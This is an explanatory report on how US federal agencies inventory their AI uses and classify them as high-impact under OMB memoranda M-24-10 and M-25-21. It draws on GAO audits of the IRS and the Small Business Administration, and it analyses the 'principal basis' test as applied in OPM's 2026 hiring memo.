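# US federal AI inventories and the misclassification of risky systems

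## The federal AI inventory and its risk categories

The federal AI use case inventory is a public list of how US government agencies use artificial intelligence. Each civilian agency lists its uses once a year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes the rules for agency AI, merges those lists into a single file. Each entry describes one use case, meaning one application of AI to one agency purpose, so the same product can appear more than once. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, linked entries across three years of the file and found two Justice Department entries titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR", one from the firearms and explosives bureau and one from the US National Central Bureau.

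Since 2024, agencies have also had to assign each entry a risk class. An agency that puts a use in the top class must test the system, assess its impact, train the staff who work with it and, where appropriate, give the people it affects a way to appeal. The same rules require none of this for lower classes, so an agency's own choice of class determines whether it has to do this work.

### Where the duty comes from

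*Executive Order 13960* (Trump, 2020), issued on December 3, 2020, first directed agencies to list their AI uses and share the lists with one another and the public. Congress wrote the duty into law in the Advancing American AI Act of December 23, 2022. The act's inventory section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2022), requires OMB's director to make every agency head prepare an inventory within 60 days of enactment "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". By that count, the statutory duty lapses around February 2028 unless Congress renews it.

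The early inventories had no column for risk. Shalanda Young, OMB's director under President Biden, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), better known as M-24-10. The memorandum required agencies, starting with the 2024 inventory, to identify which of their uses were "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" and to report how they were managing the risks of those uses.

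President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind M-24-10 when he returned to office, but his OMB kept most of the memorandum's framework. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 on April 3, 2025. It merged the two labels into one, "high-impact", for AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety.

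As of early December 2026, the newest public reporting instructions are those for 2025. OMB may have sent agencies a 2026 version without publishing it, since the last cycle began that way. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, obtained the 2025 instructions as an internal document in June 2025. NASA's *AI Inventory* (2026) mentions a submission to OMB "for 2026", which could just as well mean the 2025 inventory that agencies published early in 2026. Agencies must still produce inventories, sometimes under a new name. The Department of Agriculture now calls its page the *Super Intelligence Inventory* and uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" throughout, but the page still cites the 2020 order.

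### From the data call to the public file

One inventory entry, DHS-2556, is the Department of Homeland Security's AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool.

Each inventory cycle starts when OMB issues its instructions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until December 22, 2025 to submit their inventories and until January 28, 2026 to post them. The 43-day government shutdown had pushed these dates back from November and December. Every agency must have a chief AI officer, a senior official who maintains its inventory. OMB lets each agency decide how to collect its entries, and NASA does so through an internal working group on AI. Officials who are unsure whether something belongs in the inventory should "err on the side of inclusion", except for a few categories that the rules exclude.

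In practice, the office that runs the tool then answers the questionnaire, or supplies the facts to whoever does. Vought wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to identify and accept the risks of a use, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the mission outcome. The 2025 questionnaire has 23 general fields. They cover the problem the AI is meant to solve, its expected benefits, its outputs, its vendor, the data behind it, its stage of development and whether it involves personal information. One field is the multiple-choice question "Is the AI use case high-impact?"

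M-25-21 lists 15 categories of purpose that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including traffic control, patient diagnosis, crime forecasting and pre-employment screening. Homeland Security classed the resume screener, which falls under pre-employment screening, as high-impact. To decide otherwise, "an appropriate agency official" would have had to notify the chief AI officer in writing. The list is not exhaustive, and agencies should apply the definition of high-impact to all other uses as well, but an official who decides that an unlisted use is not high-impact does not have to give the chief AI officer written notice.

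Under M-25-21, the chief AI officer sets up the process for making determinations, tracks them centrally, and may reopen any of them at any time and declare the use high-impact. The memorandum does not require the officer to approve a determination before it takes effect, though an agency may add that step. The previous rule, in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), was stricter because it treated a use on the presumed list as rights- or safety-impacting unless the chief AI officer determined that it was not. The officer then had to recertify the full list of such determinations, report it to OMB and publish it.

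It is less clear what OMB now receives. The body of M-25-21 requires chief AI officers to supply determinations "upon request", but the table of actions at the end requires agencies to report them to OMB every year. The 2025 reporting instructions include a form for waivers but no separate one for determinations. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination with its justification.

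The agency then posts its entries on its own website as a spreadsheet. It may withhold information that the law protects from disclosure and remove the column of use case IDs. The file can change after it is posted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first released its list on February 10, 2026, about two weeks after the deadline, and EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) includes replacement files from April and May.

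Finally, OMB compiles the posted files and publishes the compilation on GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, OMB last updated the 2025 compilation on April 14, 2026, so that version doesn't include the EPA's May revision. OMB reviews submissions with agencies "in line with OMB's required data fields", which sounds like a check for missing answers. The instructions don't describe any step in which OMB, or anyone else outside the agency, checks whether a classification is correct.

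### What the class decides

In 2025 an agency could choose among three classes:

- High-impact: the use meets the definition.
- Presumed high-impact but determined not: the use falls in one of OMB's 15 categories, but the agency has decided that it does not meet the definition. The entry must include a written justification.
- Not high-impact: everything else. The entry needs no justification.

Only the first class triggers the minimum practices, the safeguards that M-25-21 attaches to risky AI. There are seven:

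1. Testing before deployment, under conditions that reflect the real use, with a plan to mitigate risks. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or data has to test from the outside, by querying the system and observing its outputs.
2. A written impact assessment before deployment. It covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. A reviewer from the agency who took no part in development must comment on it, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.
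3. Ongoing monitoring for poor performance and harmful effects.
4. Periodic training for the people who operate the system, specific to that system.
5. Human oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Timely human review, and a chance to appeal, for people whom an AI-enabled decision harms.
7. A way for users and the public to give feedback.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they had all this in place, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

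Carrying out the minimum practices and reporting on them are separate duties. The questionnaire has nine more fields about these practices, which agencies fill in only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. The public inventory also lists high-impact systems that are in development or in a pilot, but it doesn't yet describe their safeguards.

An agency can keep a use in the top class and still skip some of the minimum practices through a pilot exemption or a waiver. The pilot exemption covers programs of limited scale and duration that the chief AI officer has certified and tracks centrally. People must be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices "where practicable". The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would raise the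 overall risk to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify it every year. The agency publishes a summary.

Putting a use in a lower risk class requires much less paperwork than a waiver and removes all seven practices at once. For a use on the presumed list, a lower-ranking official can make the determination and notify the chief AI officer. For a use off the list, the official ticks a box. An agency that finds the safeguards burdensome therefore has an obvious reason to argue that a use falls outside the definition instead of seeking a waiver. This is an inference from the rules and does not show that any particular agency has done so.

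### The size of the record

The inventory has grown about fivefold in two years, and its questions have changed each time.

| Inventory year | Entries | Fields | Entries with a risk label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 | None: the file had no risk class |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | 351 rights- or safety-impacting (16.5%) |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | 445 high-impact (12.3%), plus 110 presumed high-impact but determined not |

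The federal AI inventory grew by 69% between the complete 2024 and 2025 counts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives this figure, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%. Government Executive used the same 2025 total but reported 105% growth because it started from an incomplete 2024 count. It used the 1,757 entries in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) as of December 17, 2024, one day after the deadline, when 37 agencies had submitted. Five weeks later, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had 2,133 entries from 41 agencies. The 376 additional entries came from Justice (240), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16).

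The early file, from December 2024, is even less suitable for studying risk. It had 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses, and the later one had 351. The difference of 124 is the number that the Justice Department reported. The early file is therefore missing more than a third of that year's risky uses, including all of those at the Justice Department, which runs the FBI and the federal prisons.

Even the 69% increase overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, accounting for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase, but a NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to report research and development uses that it previously left out. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, said the overall rise probably reflected both better reporting and new uses, as well as the change at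 NASA.

NASA's entries also exaggerate the fall in the share of risky uses, from 16.5% to 12.3%. Almost none of them are high-impact, so they raise the total but add little to the number of risky uses. Without NASA in either year, the 2025 share would be about 14%. Part of the decline therefore comes from differences in what agencies reported. The rest could come from many harmless new office tools, the change of definition, or agencies reclassifying risky systems as lower risk, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

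### Four ways the record can fail

An inventory of this kind can go wrong in four ways, and critics of it often run them together.

The simplest reporting failure is omission, in which an agency uses an AI system but does not list it. Under-classification means that an agency lists a system in a lower risk class than the governing definition supports. A downgrade occurs when an agency moves a system it had already reported as risky to a lower class. Reasons are missing when an agency doesn't explain a classification, or gives an explanation so general that it would fit any system.

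Downgrades, misclassifications and missing reasons overlap only in part. A downgrade can be proper, because the agency may have narrowed what the tool does or because M-25-21 defines risk differently from M-24-10. A system can also be misclassified without a downgrade, if its first entry put it in too low a class. Missing reasons are a defect even when the class is right, because an outsider cannot tell whether the decision was sound or merely convenient.

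Omissions and downgrades also require different evidence. An omitted system does not appear in that year's file, so someone has to find it in an earlier inventory, a contract or an audit. Identifying a downgrade requires matching a system's entry to the previous year's, which is hard because the public 2024 file has no ID column and 704 of the 2025 entries have no ID. Das and colleagues had to pair entries by title and similarity of description, and they reviewed doubtful pairs manually. They matched 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025. The unmatched 2025 entries include both new systems and renamed old ones, in unknown proportions. The comparison cannot extend to 2023 because that year's inventory had no risk classes.

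Under-classification is the hardest to establish because the inventory contains only what agencies report about themselves. Those reports are not always reliable, even on simpler matters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed early inventories and recommended that fifteen agencies update theirs to include required information and align the data with guidance. A careful reader can find inconsistencies in the risk classes, but these do not prove that a system was under-classified. PATTERN, a Justice Department tool that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, was listed as rights-impacting in both of its 2024 entries. Its two 2025 entries both gave recidivism risk scores as the output, but the Office of Justice Programs classed its entry as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. One of the two may well be wrong. However,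 the definition depends on what an office does with a score, and two offices can use the same score differently. Settling the question would require finding out how prison staff use the score, and the 2025 questionnaire has no field for that.

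## Systems that never reach the inventory

The disagreement over PATTERN is visible because both Justice Department offices listed the tool. If the Bureau of Prisons had left it out, the file would contain only the high-impact entry and show no disagreement. An unlisted system has no classification to check, so omissions have to be found before any other failure can be.

M-25-21's safeguards apply to a high-impact use whether or not the agency lists it in its inventory. In practice, though, most checks start from the inventory. For example, a chief AI officer can reopen a determination only if someone has already made one.

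Many systems are missing from the public inventory for lawful reasons. OMB exempts some uses entirely, lets agencies withhold others from the public, and since 2025 has let them report common commercial tools on a single form. Other systems are missing because nobody reported them. Readers of the inventory can't tell these cases apart, so most of the evidence on unreported systems comes from auditors who went into the agencies.

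### What agencies may leave out

The broadest exemption covers whole organizations. Under OMB's 2025 instructions, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit or publish an inventory. Only the intelligence agencies are also exempt from reporting waivers. As the instructions are worded, the Defense Department must therefore publish a summary when it waives a safeguard, even for a system it did not have to list.

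The Defense Department has also struggled to keep a list for its own use. In March 2022, GAO found that the department had no high-level plan for building a comprehensive AI inventory and recommended that it develop one. By November 2023, the department had not fully carried out the recommendations from that review.

Other agencies may leave out AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. The exemption does not cover ordinary law enforcement, so a tool that helps tax investigators build a criminal case belongs in the inventory, even if the agency has good reason to keep the details private.

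OMB also exempts basic and applied research, with exceptions. An agency must list a research use if the aim is to build a particular application for the agency, or if the agency has an approved agreement to move the AI into operations. It must also list any research AI that already controls or significantly influences a decision about individuals. Without that last exception, an agency could keep a tool off the inventory by calling it research, even while using it to make decisions about people.

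An agency must still report sensitive uses to OMB, and it indicates on the questionnaire whether to withhold each entry from the public. The legal grounds for withholding include the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency must still publish any fields it can release. OMB does not let agencies withhold an entry because the tool isn't public-facing, to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment.

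The instructions don't require agencies to publish how many uses they withheld, except where they have waived a safeguard for one of those uses. The number can be large. For fiscal year 2022, GAO counted 1,241 uses in the inventories that 20 agencies sent to OMB, and the agencies published 888 of them. They had marked the other 353, more than a quarter, as not releasable or had left that question blank.

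### One form for common commercial AI

In 2024, the questionnaire asked whether each use was one of 19 common commercial tasks. In 2025, OMB moved this question to a separate form that each agency fills in once to certify which of 20 tasks it uses commercial AI for. The tasks include drafting documents, summarizing reports, writing code, sorting incoming email and unlocking phones by facial recognition.

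OMB argues that individual reporting has become impracticable because so much office software now contains AI, but that the statute doesn't let agencies omit these uses altogether. This is fair, since a separate entry for every office that uses a meeting summarizer would make the inventory much longer and hardly more informative.

The change means that there is no public account of how people use the most widespread AI in government. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, on the 2025 form. The form had no questions about what data went into these tools or who checked their output. FedScoop reported that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*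 adds estimated license counts for each category of use. These give a rough idea of how many employees can use a tool, but they don't show what anyone does with it.

The new form also makes the two years hard to compare. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarize long reports rose from 39.0% to 86.7%. Das and colleagues think part of this rise is real adoption and part comes from the new form, since a single yes now covers a whole agency.

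High-impact uses of commercial tools still need their own entries, but the form sorts AI by task, and the same task can be trivial in one office and serious in another. An official who uses a chatbot to summarize a market study is doing ordinary office work. If another official uses the same chatbot to summarize a disability claimant's file, and reads only the summary before deciding, the summary could well be a principal basis for the decision. Both uses match the item "Summarizing the key points of a lengthy report using AI", but the second should have its own entry.

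Someone has to recognize that a use is high-impact before the agency reports. Agencies list most AI uses and then classify them, but for these commercial tasks, the class determines whether a use gets an individual entry at all. If an agency never considers whether a chatbot use is high-impact, it will certify the task on the form, and the public record won't show that it skipped the question.

The 2025 rules produce these different records:

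| Type of AI | What OMB receives | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department and intelligence agencies | No inventory | No inventory |
| National security systems at other agencies | No entry | No entry |
| Basic and applied research, with exceptions | No entry | No entry |
| Sensitive uses | An entry | Whatever the agency can lawfully release |
| Common commercial tasks | One form per agency | A list of tasks for the whole agency |
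| High-impact uses of commercial tools | An individual entry | An individual entry, unless the law protects it |

### What GAO found at the tax agency

The most detailed evidence of unreported systems concerns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), auditors checked the IRS's internal list of AI uses for missing tools.

The IRS's internal list had 126 active uses in June 2025, up from the 10 that the agency reported in August 2022. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 as exempt from public reporting: 46 as sensitive, 10 as research and nine as both. The other 61 could be published in the inventory of the Treasury, its parent department, which includes the IRS's entries. When the Treasury posted that inventory in January 2026, only 25 of the 61 had individual entries, or roughly one in five of all the uses on the June list.

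IRS officials told GAO that some of the other 36 were left out of the inventory because the people responsible for them asked, or because the Treasury withheld them. OMB does not list such a request as grounds for exclusion, although there may have been a lawful reason behind it. Some of the 36 may also have ended by January or moved to the commercial form. It is unclear how many the agency should have published.

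The IRS's AI governance team had these systems on its internal list, so it could still check whether an unpublished use was high-impact. GAO also found tools that were missing from that list. In June 2025, it included none of the Criminal Investigation unit's several contracted AI tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases. It also left out the AI that ID.me, a private contractor, uses to verify taxpayers' identities, including its biometric technology. The IRS began adding two ID.me entries after GAO reported the gap.

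To find systems missing from the inventory, GAO reviewed other documents and interviewed the officials responsible for tools that seemed to belong on it. Its data tests could not detect these omissions because they checked existing entries for blank fields and inconsistent dates. GAO first reported the ID.me gap in a separate audit of how the IRS verifies identities. Such reviews can find examples, but they can't show how many other systems are missing.

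GAO found mostly mundane reasons for the omissions. Under the IRS's 2025 policy, all unclassified AI generally belonged on the internal list, but the policy did not explicitly mention contracted tools or law enforcement. The agency-wide requests for new entries didn't mention them either. Officials responsible for the missing tools knew that the IRS had a governance process for AI, but not that it covered contracted tools.

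Criminal Investigation officials also said that OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools, and that they planned to submit seven more uses now that the 2025 instructions were clearer. They added that they might have left some uses out because listing them would have revealed information to people outside law enforcement. For such uses, GAO suggested putting a brief, high-level entry on the main list and keeping the details on a separate one.

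AI was harder to find in contracts. Officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI in its service. Procurement staff explained that contracts tend to describe the result an agency wants rather than the technology that will produce it, so a keyword search for "AI" can miss relevant ones. Even so, an official who had tested keyword searches thought they were feasible. The IRS also had contract-management software, included on the June 2025 list, with an AI feature for searching the full text of contracts. As of May 2025, procurement officials had no plans to review existing contracts for AI, and thousands of contract documents remained unexamined.

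Agencies had failed to track outside tools before. In June 2021, GAO reported that 20 agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition systems, and that most did not track the non-federal systems their employees used. It recommended that 13 agencies start tracking them, and ten had done so by November 2023.

The IRS added some AI uses to its internal list only after a long delay. It began work in November 2022 on a tool that flags possible insider threats among employees and other users of its systems, but the tool did not appear on the list until June 2025. Another 43 uses that began before August 2022 were missing until 2023 or later. Officials blamed changing requirements and the time it took to explain them across the agency.

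Other uses were hidden inside an existing entry. The IRS had a model that helped select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units later adopted it to choose taxpayers for risk-based audits, and the IRS kept all three uses in one entry. The agency told GAO that the uses had a similar goal and did not need separate entries. GAO disagreed, partly because separate entries would let the IRS decide whether each use was high-impact. GAO has the better argument, since a classification that suits research audits may not suit enforcement.

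The entries were often incomplete. Over a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% of entries lacked a status or a stage of development. The IRS introduced quality reviews of each entry in 2024 but suspended them in early 2025, after the governance team lost staff. In May 2025, officials said they were accepting entries with little more than a name, contacts and a business unit, because they preferred partial information to none. That is a sensible choice for a short-staffed office, but it leaves nobody outside the responsible unit with enough information to judge the risk.

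The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include searching existing contracts and telling staff that contracted and law enforcement AI belongs in the inventory. A new IRS policy from February 2026 covers both kinds of tool. It also restores an independent expert review for uses the agency has designated high-impact, but only tools in the inventory can get that review. GAO's recommendation tracker lists all eight as open, and the IRS's progress letter is due in fall 2026.

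### Four years without a public list

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which provides loans, advice and contracting help to small firms, published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to GAO's May 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO's report on the IRS has the same main title but is a separate document.

The SBA adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs, but from 2021 to 2023 officials believed that the agency had no AI it needed to report. They told GAO that they had missed the tool because nobody had asked about AI outside the Office of the Chief Information Officer.

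GAO had also missed the tool in its 2023 review of federal inventories, which counted the SBA among three agencies that reported no AI uses. The review started from what agencies reported, so it was unlikely to find a tool that the SBA had overlooked.

The SBA did better at finding its systems in 2024. It set up a central form for offices to submit their uses and compiled an internal list of 21. It announced on its website that it would release an inventory by December, but never did. Officials could not tell GAO why, or even whether the agency had sent the list to OMB as required. The responsible staff had left, and there was no record of the key decisions.

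In March 2025, the SBA paused all its AI uses for a management review. It published its first inventory on March 12, 2026, about six weeks after the government-wide deadline. That inventory listed seven uses with 2025 operational dates, but officials said these were still in early development and had no end users.

According to SBA officials, all 21 uses on the 2024 list had been shut down or paused, or had never been deployed, by March 2025. OMB's instructions define a "retired" use as one that appeared in the agency's previous inventory. The SBA had not published a previous inventory, so under that definition it may not have had to report the tools it had shut down. A system can therefore be used and shut down without ever having a public entry or a risk class.

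The SBA agreed to GAO's recommendation to write reporting procedures and assign responsibility for them, but GAO lists that recommendation as open too. A House bill, the *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, would require the SBA to carry it out.

### Earlier audits and unstable counts

In the early years, many agencies published no inventory. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, a Stanford study (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), searched for the inventories of up to 220 agencies in October and November 2022. Nearly half had not published one, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The study relied on public material, so it would have missed an inventory that an agency had sent only to OMB.

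They blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with vague rules about which agencies and kinds of AI the requirement covered. They also recommended that the rules specify how to interpret a missing inventory, which could mean either that the agency used no AI or that it had ignored the order. OMB's 2025 instructions require any agency that uses no AI to post a notice saying so.

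A year later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 20 inventories that agencies had sent to OMB and found 15 incomplete or inaccurate. Most of the problems involved entries that agencies had listed, rather than systems they had left out. Thirteen agencies omitted required details such as the stage of development or the responsible office. Nine included a total of 277 research uses, which the rules then excluded. Four listed some uses twice, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. Agencies' explanations included staff errors and different readings of the instructions.

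The five agencies without such problems, including the Justice Department, had given complete information about the uses they reported, but GAO did not establish that they had reported every use.

NASA's inventories show how much a count can change when only the reporting changes. NASA reported 390 uses for fiscal year 2022, more than any other agency in GAO's review, and was one of the nine agencies that had wrongly included research. Its count later fell to 18, then rose to 425 in 2025. The agency told FedScoop that the 2025 increase came from new reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 submission.

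The Department of Energy's count has swung for similar reasons. It rose in 2023, when the department cited a clarification of what counted as research and development, then fell in 2024 and rose again to 340 in 2025. GAO also reports that agencies had to list every regression model, however basic, in 2023 but not in 2024.

A growing inventory is therefore weak evidence that agencies are omitting fewer systems. The size of a change also does not show how much it matters. The seven uses that the IRS's criminal investigators planned to submit would barely change the government-wide total, but they come from law enforcement, where OMB presumes several kinds of AI to be high-impact.

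## The "principal basis" test for high-impact AI

Once a system is in the inventory, the agency has to classify it. Most disputes about classification concern the phrase "principal basis" in OMB's definition of high-impact AI. Neither of OMB's memoranda defines the phrase, so agencies have had to decide for themselves what it means when software does part of a job and a person does the rest.

### The definition, clause by clause

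Under the 2025 definition, Vought classes AI as high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- their access to critical government resources or services
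- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified government information

Agencies are supposed to first identify what the AI specifically produces and then evaluate that output. A single hiring product could therefore need separate evaluations for drafting interview questions, which is probably harmless, and scoring applicants, which is probably not harmless.

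The output must then be *a* principal basis, which is a lower bar than *the* principal basis. A score that counts for half of a decision could qualify, but a score that is one of twenty minor factors presumably would not. OMB gives no guidance on cases in between.

The test also requires a decision or action. This covers software that acts without waiting for a person, such as a traffic control system. Whether leaving someone out counts is less clear, and this matters a great deal for tools that rank people.

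Finally, the effect must be significant, but it doesn't have to be legally binding, because the four adjectives are alternatives. Access to employment is on the list, so a hiring decision easily passes this part of the test, and the main point left to dispute is "principal basis."

Vought writes that a high-impact determination is possible with or without human oversight, so an agency can't rule out that label just because a human signs off. A footnote adds that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. Critics therefore need to show more than a tool's purpose to establish that it is high-impact.

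The phrase did not originate with the Trump administration. Young used it in the 2024 definitions of both rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. What changed in 2025 was mostly the wording around it:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | Its output is a principal basis for a decision or action; for safety, AI that directly produces an action also counts | Its output is a principal basis for a decision or action |
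| Who the decision concerns | For rights, a specific individual or entity | No such limit |
| Effect | For safety, the potential for a significant impact is enough | Legal, material, binding or significant |
| When OMB presumes risk | The AI controls or significantly influences the outcome of a listed activity | The AI is a principal basis for a decision or action in a listed category |
| Who can rebut the presumption | Only the chief AI officer | An appropriate agency official |
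| What the rebuttal requires | A documented risk assessment of that system in its context | Written notice to the chief AI officer |

The 2025 definition is broader in one respect, since a decision about a whole neighborhood or program can now count as affecting rights without concerning a specific individual. But the changes to the presumption narrow its coverage, and they matter more.

### The presumed purposes

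OMB's 2025 list has 15 categories, shortened here:

1. Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, government facilities, emergency services, fire systems, food safety and traffic control
2. Movements of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people
3. Attack or active defense that could seriously injure people
4. Transport, design, development or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents
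5. Design, construction or testing of equipment and infrastructure that would be dangerous if it failed
6. Medical devices, diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, along with allocation of care in public insurance and control of health-insurance costs
7. Access to government facilities, and their security
8. Sanctions, trade restrictions and controls on exports, investments or shipping
9. Blocking, removing, hiding or limiting the reach of protected speech
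10. Law enforcement uses, including identifying suspects, forecasting crime, biometric identification, monitoring social media, and determinations about recidivism, sentencing or parole
11. Risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek access to the United States
12. Biometric identification that picks one person out of many in public spaces
13. Applications and eligibility for critical federal services and benefits, including fraud detection and penalties
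14. Terms and conditions of federal employment, including pre-employment screening, hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and termination
15. Translation, when the responses are legally binding or the conversation directly informs an agency decision

Young's 2024 memorandum had two lists of 14 purposes each. Several of those purposes have no counterpart in the new list, so AI used for them is no longer presumed to be risky. They include protecting the integrity of elections, controlling industrial emissions, detecting emotions or deception, spotting student cheating, and making recommendations about child custody. Another is "determining who is subject to a financial audit", which describes the IRS's audit-selection model well.

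Taken literally, the new trigger for the presumption requires an agency to find that the AI is a principal basis for a decision before OMB presumes the AI to be high-impact. The agency has by then answered the hardest question, so the presumption saves it very little work. Under the 2024 wording, a tool that significantly influenced a listed decision was presumed to be risky, and the agency then had to show that it wasn't a principal basis.

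Rebutting the presumption also became easier. In 2024, an agency had to take the same steps to rebut it as to waive the safeguards, including a risk assessment, so it gained little by choosing one over the other. In 2025, Vought kept the risk assessment for waivers but dropped it for determinations that a system is not high-impact, so a lower classification began to require less paperwork than a waiver.

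### Tools that rank, flag or summarize

The test is easy to apply when software makes a decision alone, but difficult when a person makes the decision and the AI shapes what that person sees beforehand.

If a tool flags a benefit claim as possible fraud and an investigator checks the facts before imposing a penalty, the penalty is based on the investigation. But the flag may still be a principal basis for opening the investigation, and if the agency delays payments in the meantime, that alone could have a significant effect. The classification depends on which of these decisions the agency considers, and OMB doesn't explain how to choose. Summarization tools raise the problem of omission, because an official who reads only the summary can't notice what it left out.

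Ranking is harder still. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 20 identical jobs, and an AI tool scores and ranks every application. Officials read the top 100 in full, and nobody reads the other 900. The officials judge each of the 100 on its merits, without looking at the score, and hire 20 people.

The AI was a principal basis for excluding 900 of the applicants. Officials decided how many applications to read, but the tool determined which ones. The applicant ranked 101st may have a résumé almost identical to that of the applicant ranked 100th, and only the score separates them. The AI was not a principal basis for choosing 20 people from the other 100, since officials made that choice from the applications.

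An agency might reply that it made no decision about the 900 because it never got to them. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of M-25-21. In describing the risks of AI, Vought includes cases where it isn't obvious that a decision took place, such as when an application "silently declines to take an action". That description fits the 900 well, but it isn't part of the high-impact definition, so it doesn't settle the point.

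The better reading is that the tool was a principal basis for denying 900 people further consideration, which affects their access to employment, and that this use is high-impact. The agency might argue that it only had time for 100 applications, but even if so, it would have picked a different 100 without the tool, perhaps by questionnaire score or by lottery.

The practical danger is that nobody would notice the tool's mistakes. Suppose a full reading of all 1,000 applications would have identified 20 best candidates, and the tool put only 14 of them in the top 100. The officials could review those 100 flawlessly and still miss the other six. Their notes would give good reasons for every hire, because all the errors would be in applications that nobody opened.

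### OPM's hiring memo

On August 27, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, issued a memo from its director, Scott Kupor. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* advises agencies to adopt AI throughout hiring and explains how OPM would apply the "principal basis" test. OPM consulted OMB in developing these views, but they are not official OMB determinations. Agencies remain responsible for their own classifications, and M-25-21 prevails if the memo conflicts with it.

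OPM's central argument is that an AI output generally isn't a principal basis when an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic, and adopts" the result. Kupor says that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. The review matters because it gives the decision its own justification. A human's formal approval is therefore not enough, and agencies should look in the documented workflow for whatever "in fact supplies the justification."

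The memo applies this reasoning to seven common uses:

| Use of AI | Typically not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting position descriptions and job announcements | An official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Drafting job analyses, qualification requirements, scoring plans and interview questions | Officials also validate the material against the job's actual duties | Nobody performs and documents that validation before use |
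| Screening résumés and eligibility documents | An official reviews the whole package and would reach the same result from the source documents | Officials in practice ratify the AI's output |
| Recommending whom to reject, refer or select | The official reviews the whole package and records an independent conclusion | The recorded reasons merely restate the AI's |
| Rating, ranking or scoring candidates | The official reviews the whole package and can trace each score to the scoring plan and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace or review how the AI produced the score |
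| Checking the file before a final job offer | The AI only points out administrative problems, and staff verify any flag that could remove a candidate | The output influences a candidate's ranking, rating or eligibility |
| Analyzing completed hiring in aggregate | No decision about an individual follows from the analysis | Applying the results to an individual requires a separate assessment |

OPM accepts that the three uses in the middle of the table, from screening to ranking, are presumed high-impact because their outputs "may serve" as a principal basis. This avoids the circular reading of OMB's presumption. An agency then has to use documented facts about its workflow to show that the definition doesn't apply.

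These conditions are stricter than the main conclusion suggests. OPM's model language for the written determination includes a blank for the specific facts of the agency's process and a commitment to revisit the decision if audits show that the review isn't working. An agency that filled it in honestly would explain its decision much better than one that merely repeated the definition.

However, OPM's memo does not discuss applicants who rank too low for anyone to read their packages, as in the ranking example. Its conditions for ranking tools call for an official to review "the entirety of the package" and to be able to reach the same result from the source documents. If these conditions apply to every applicant, the agency in the example does not meet them, because nobody reviewed 900 of the packages, and its tool is therefore high-impact.

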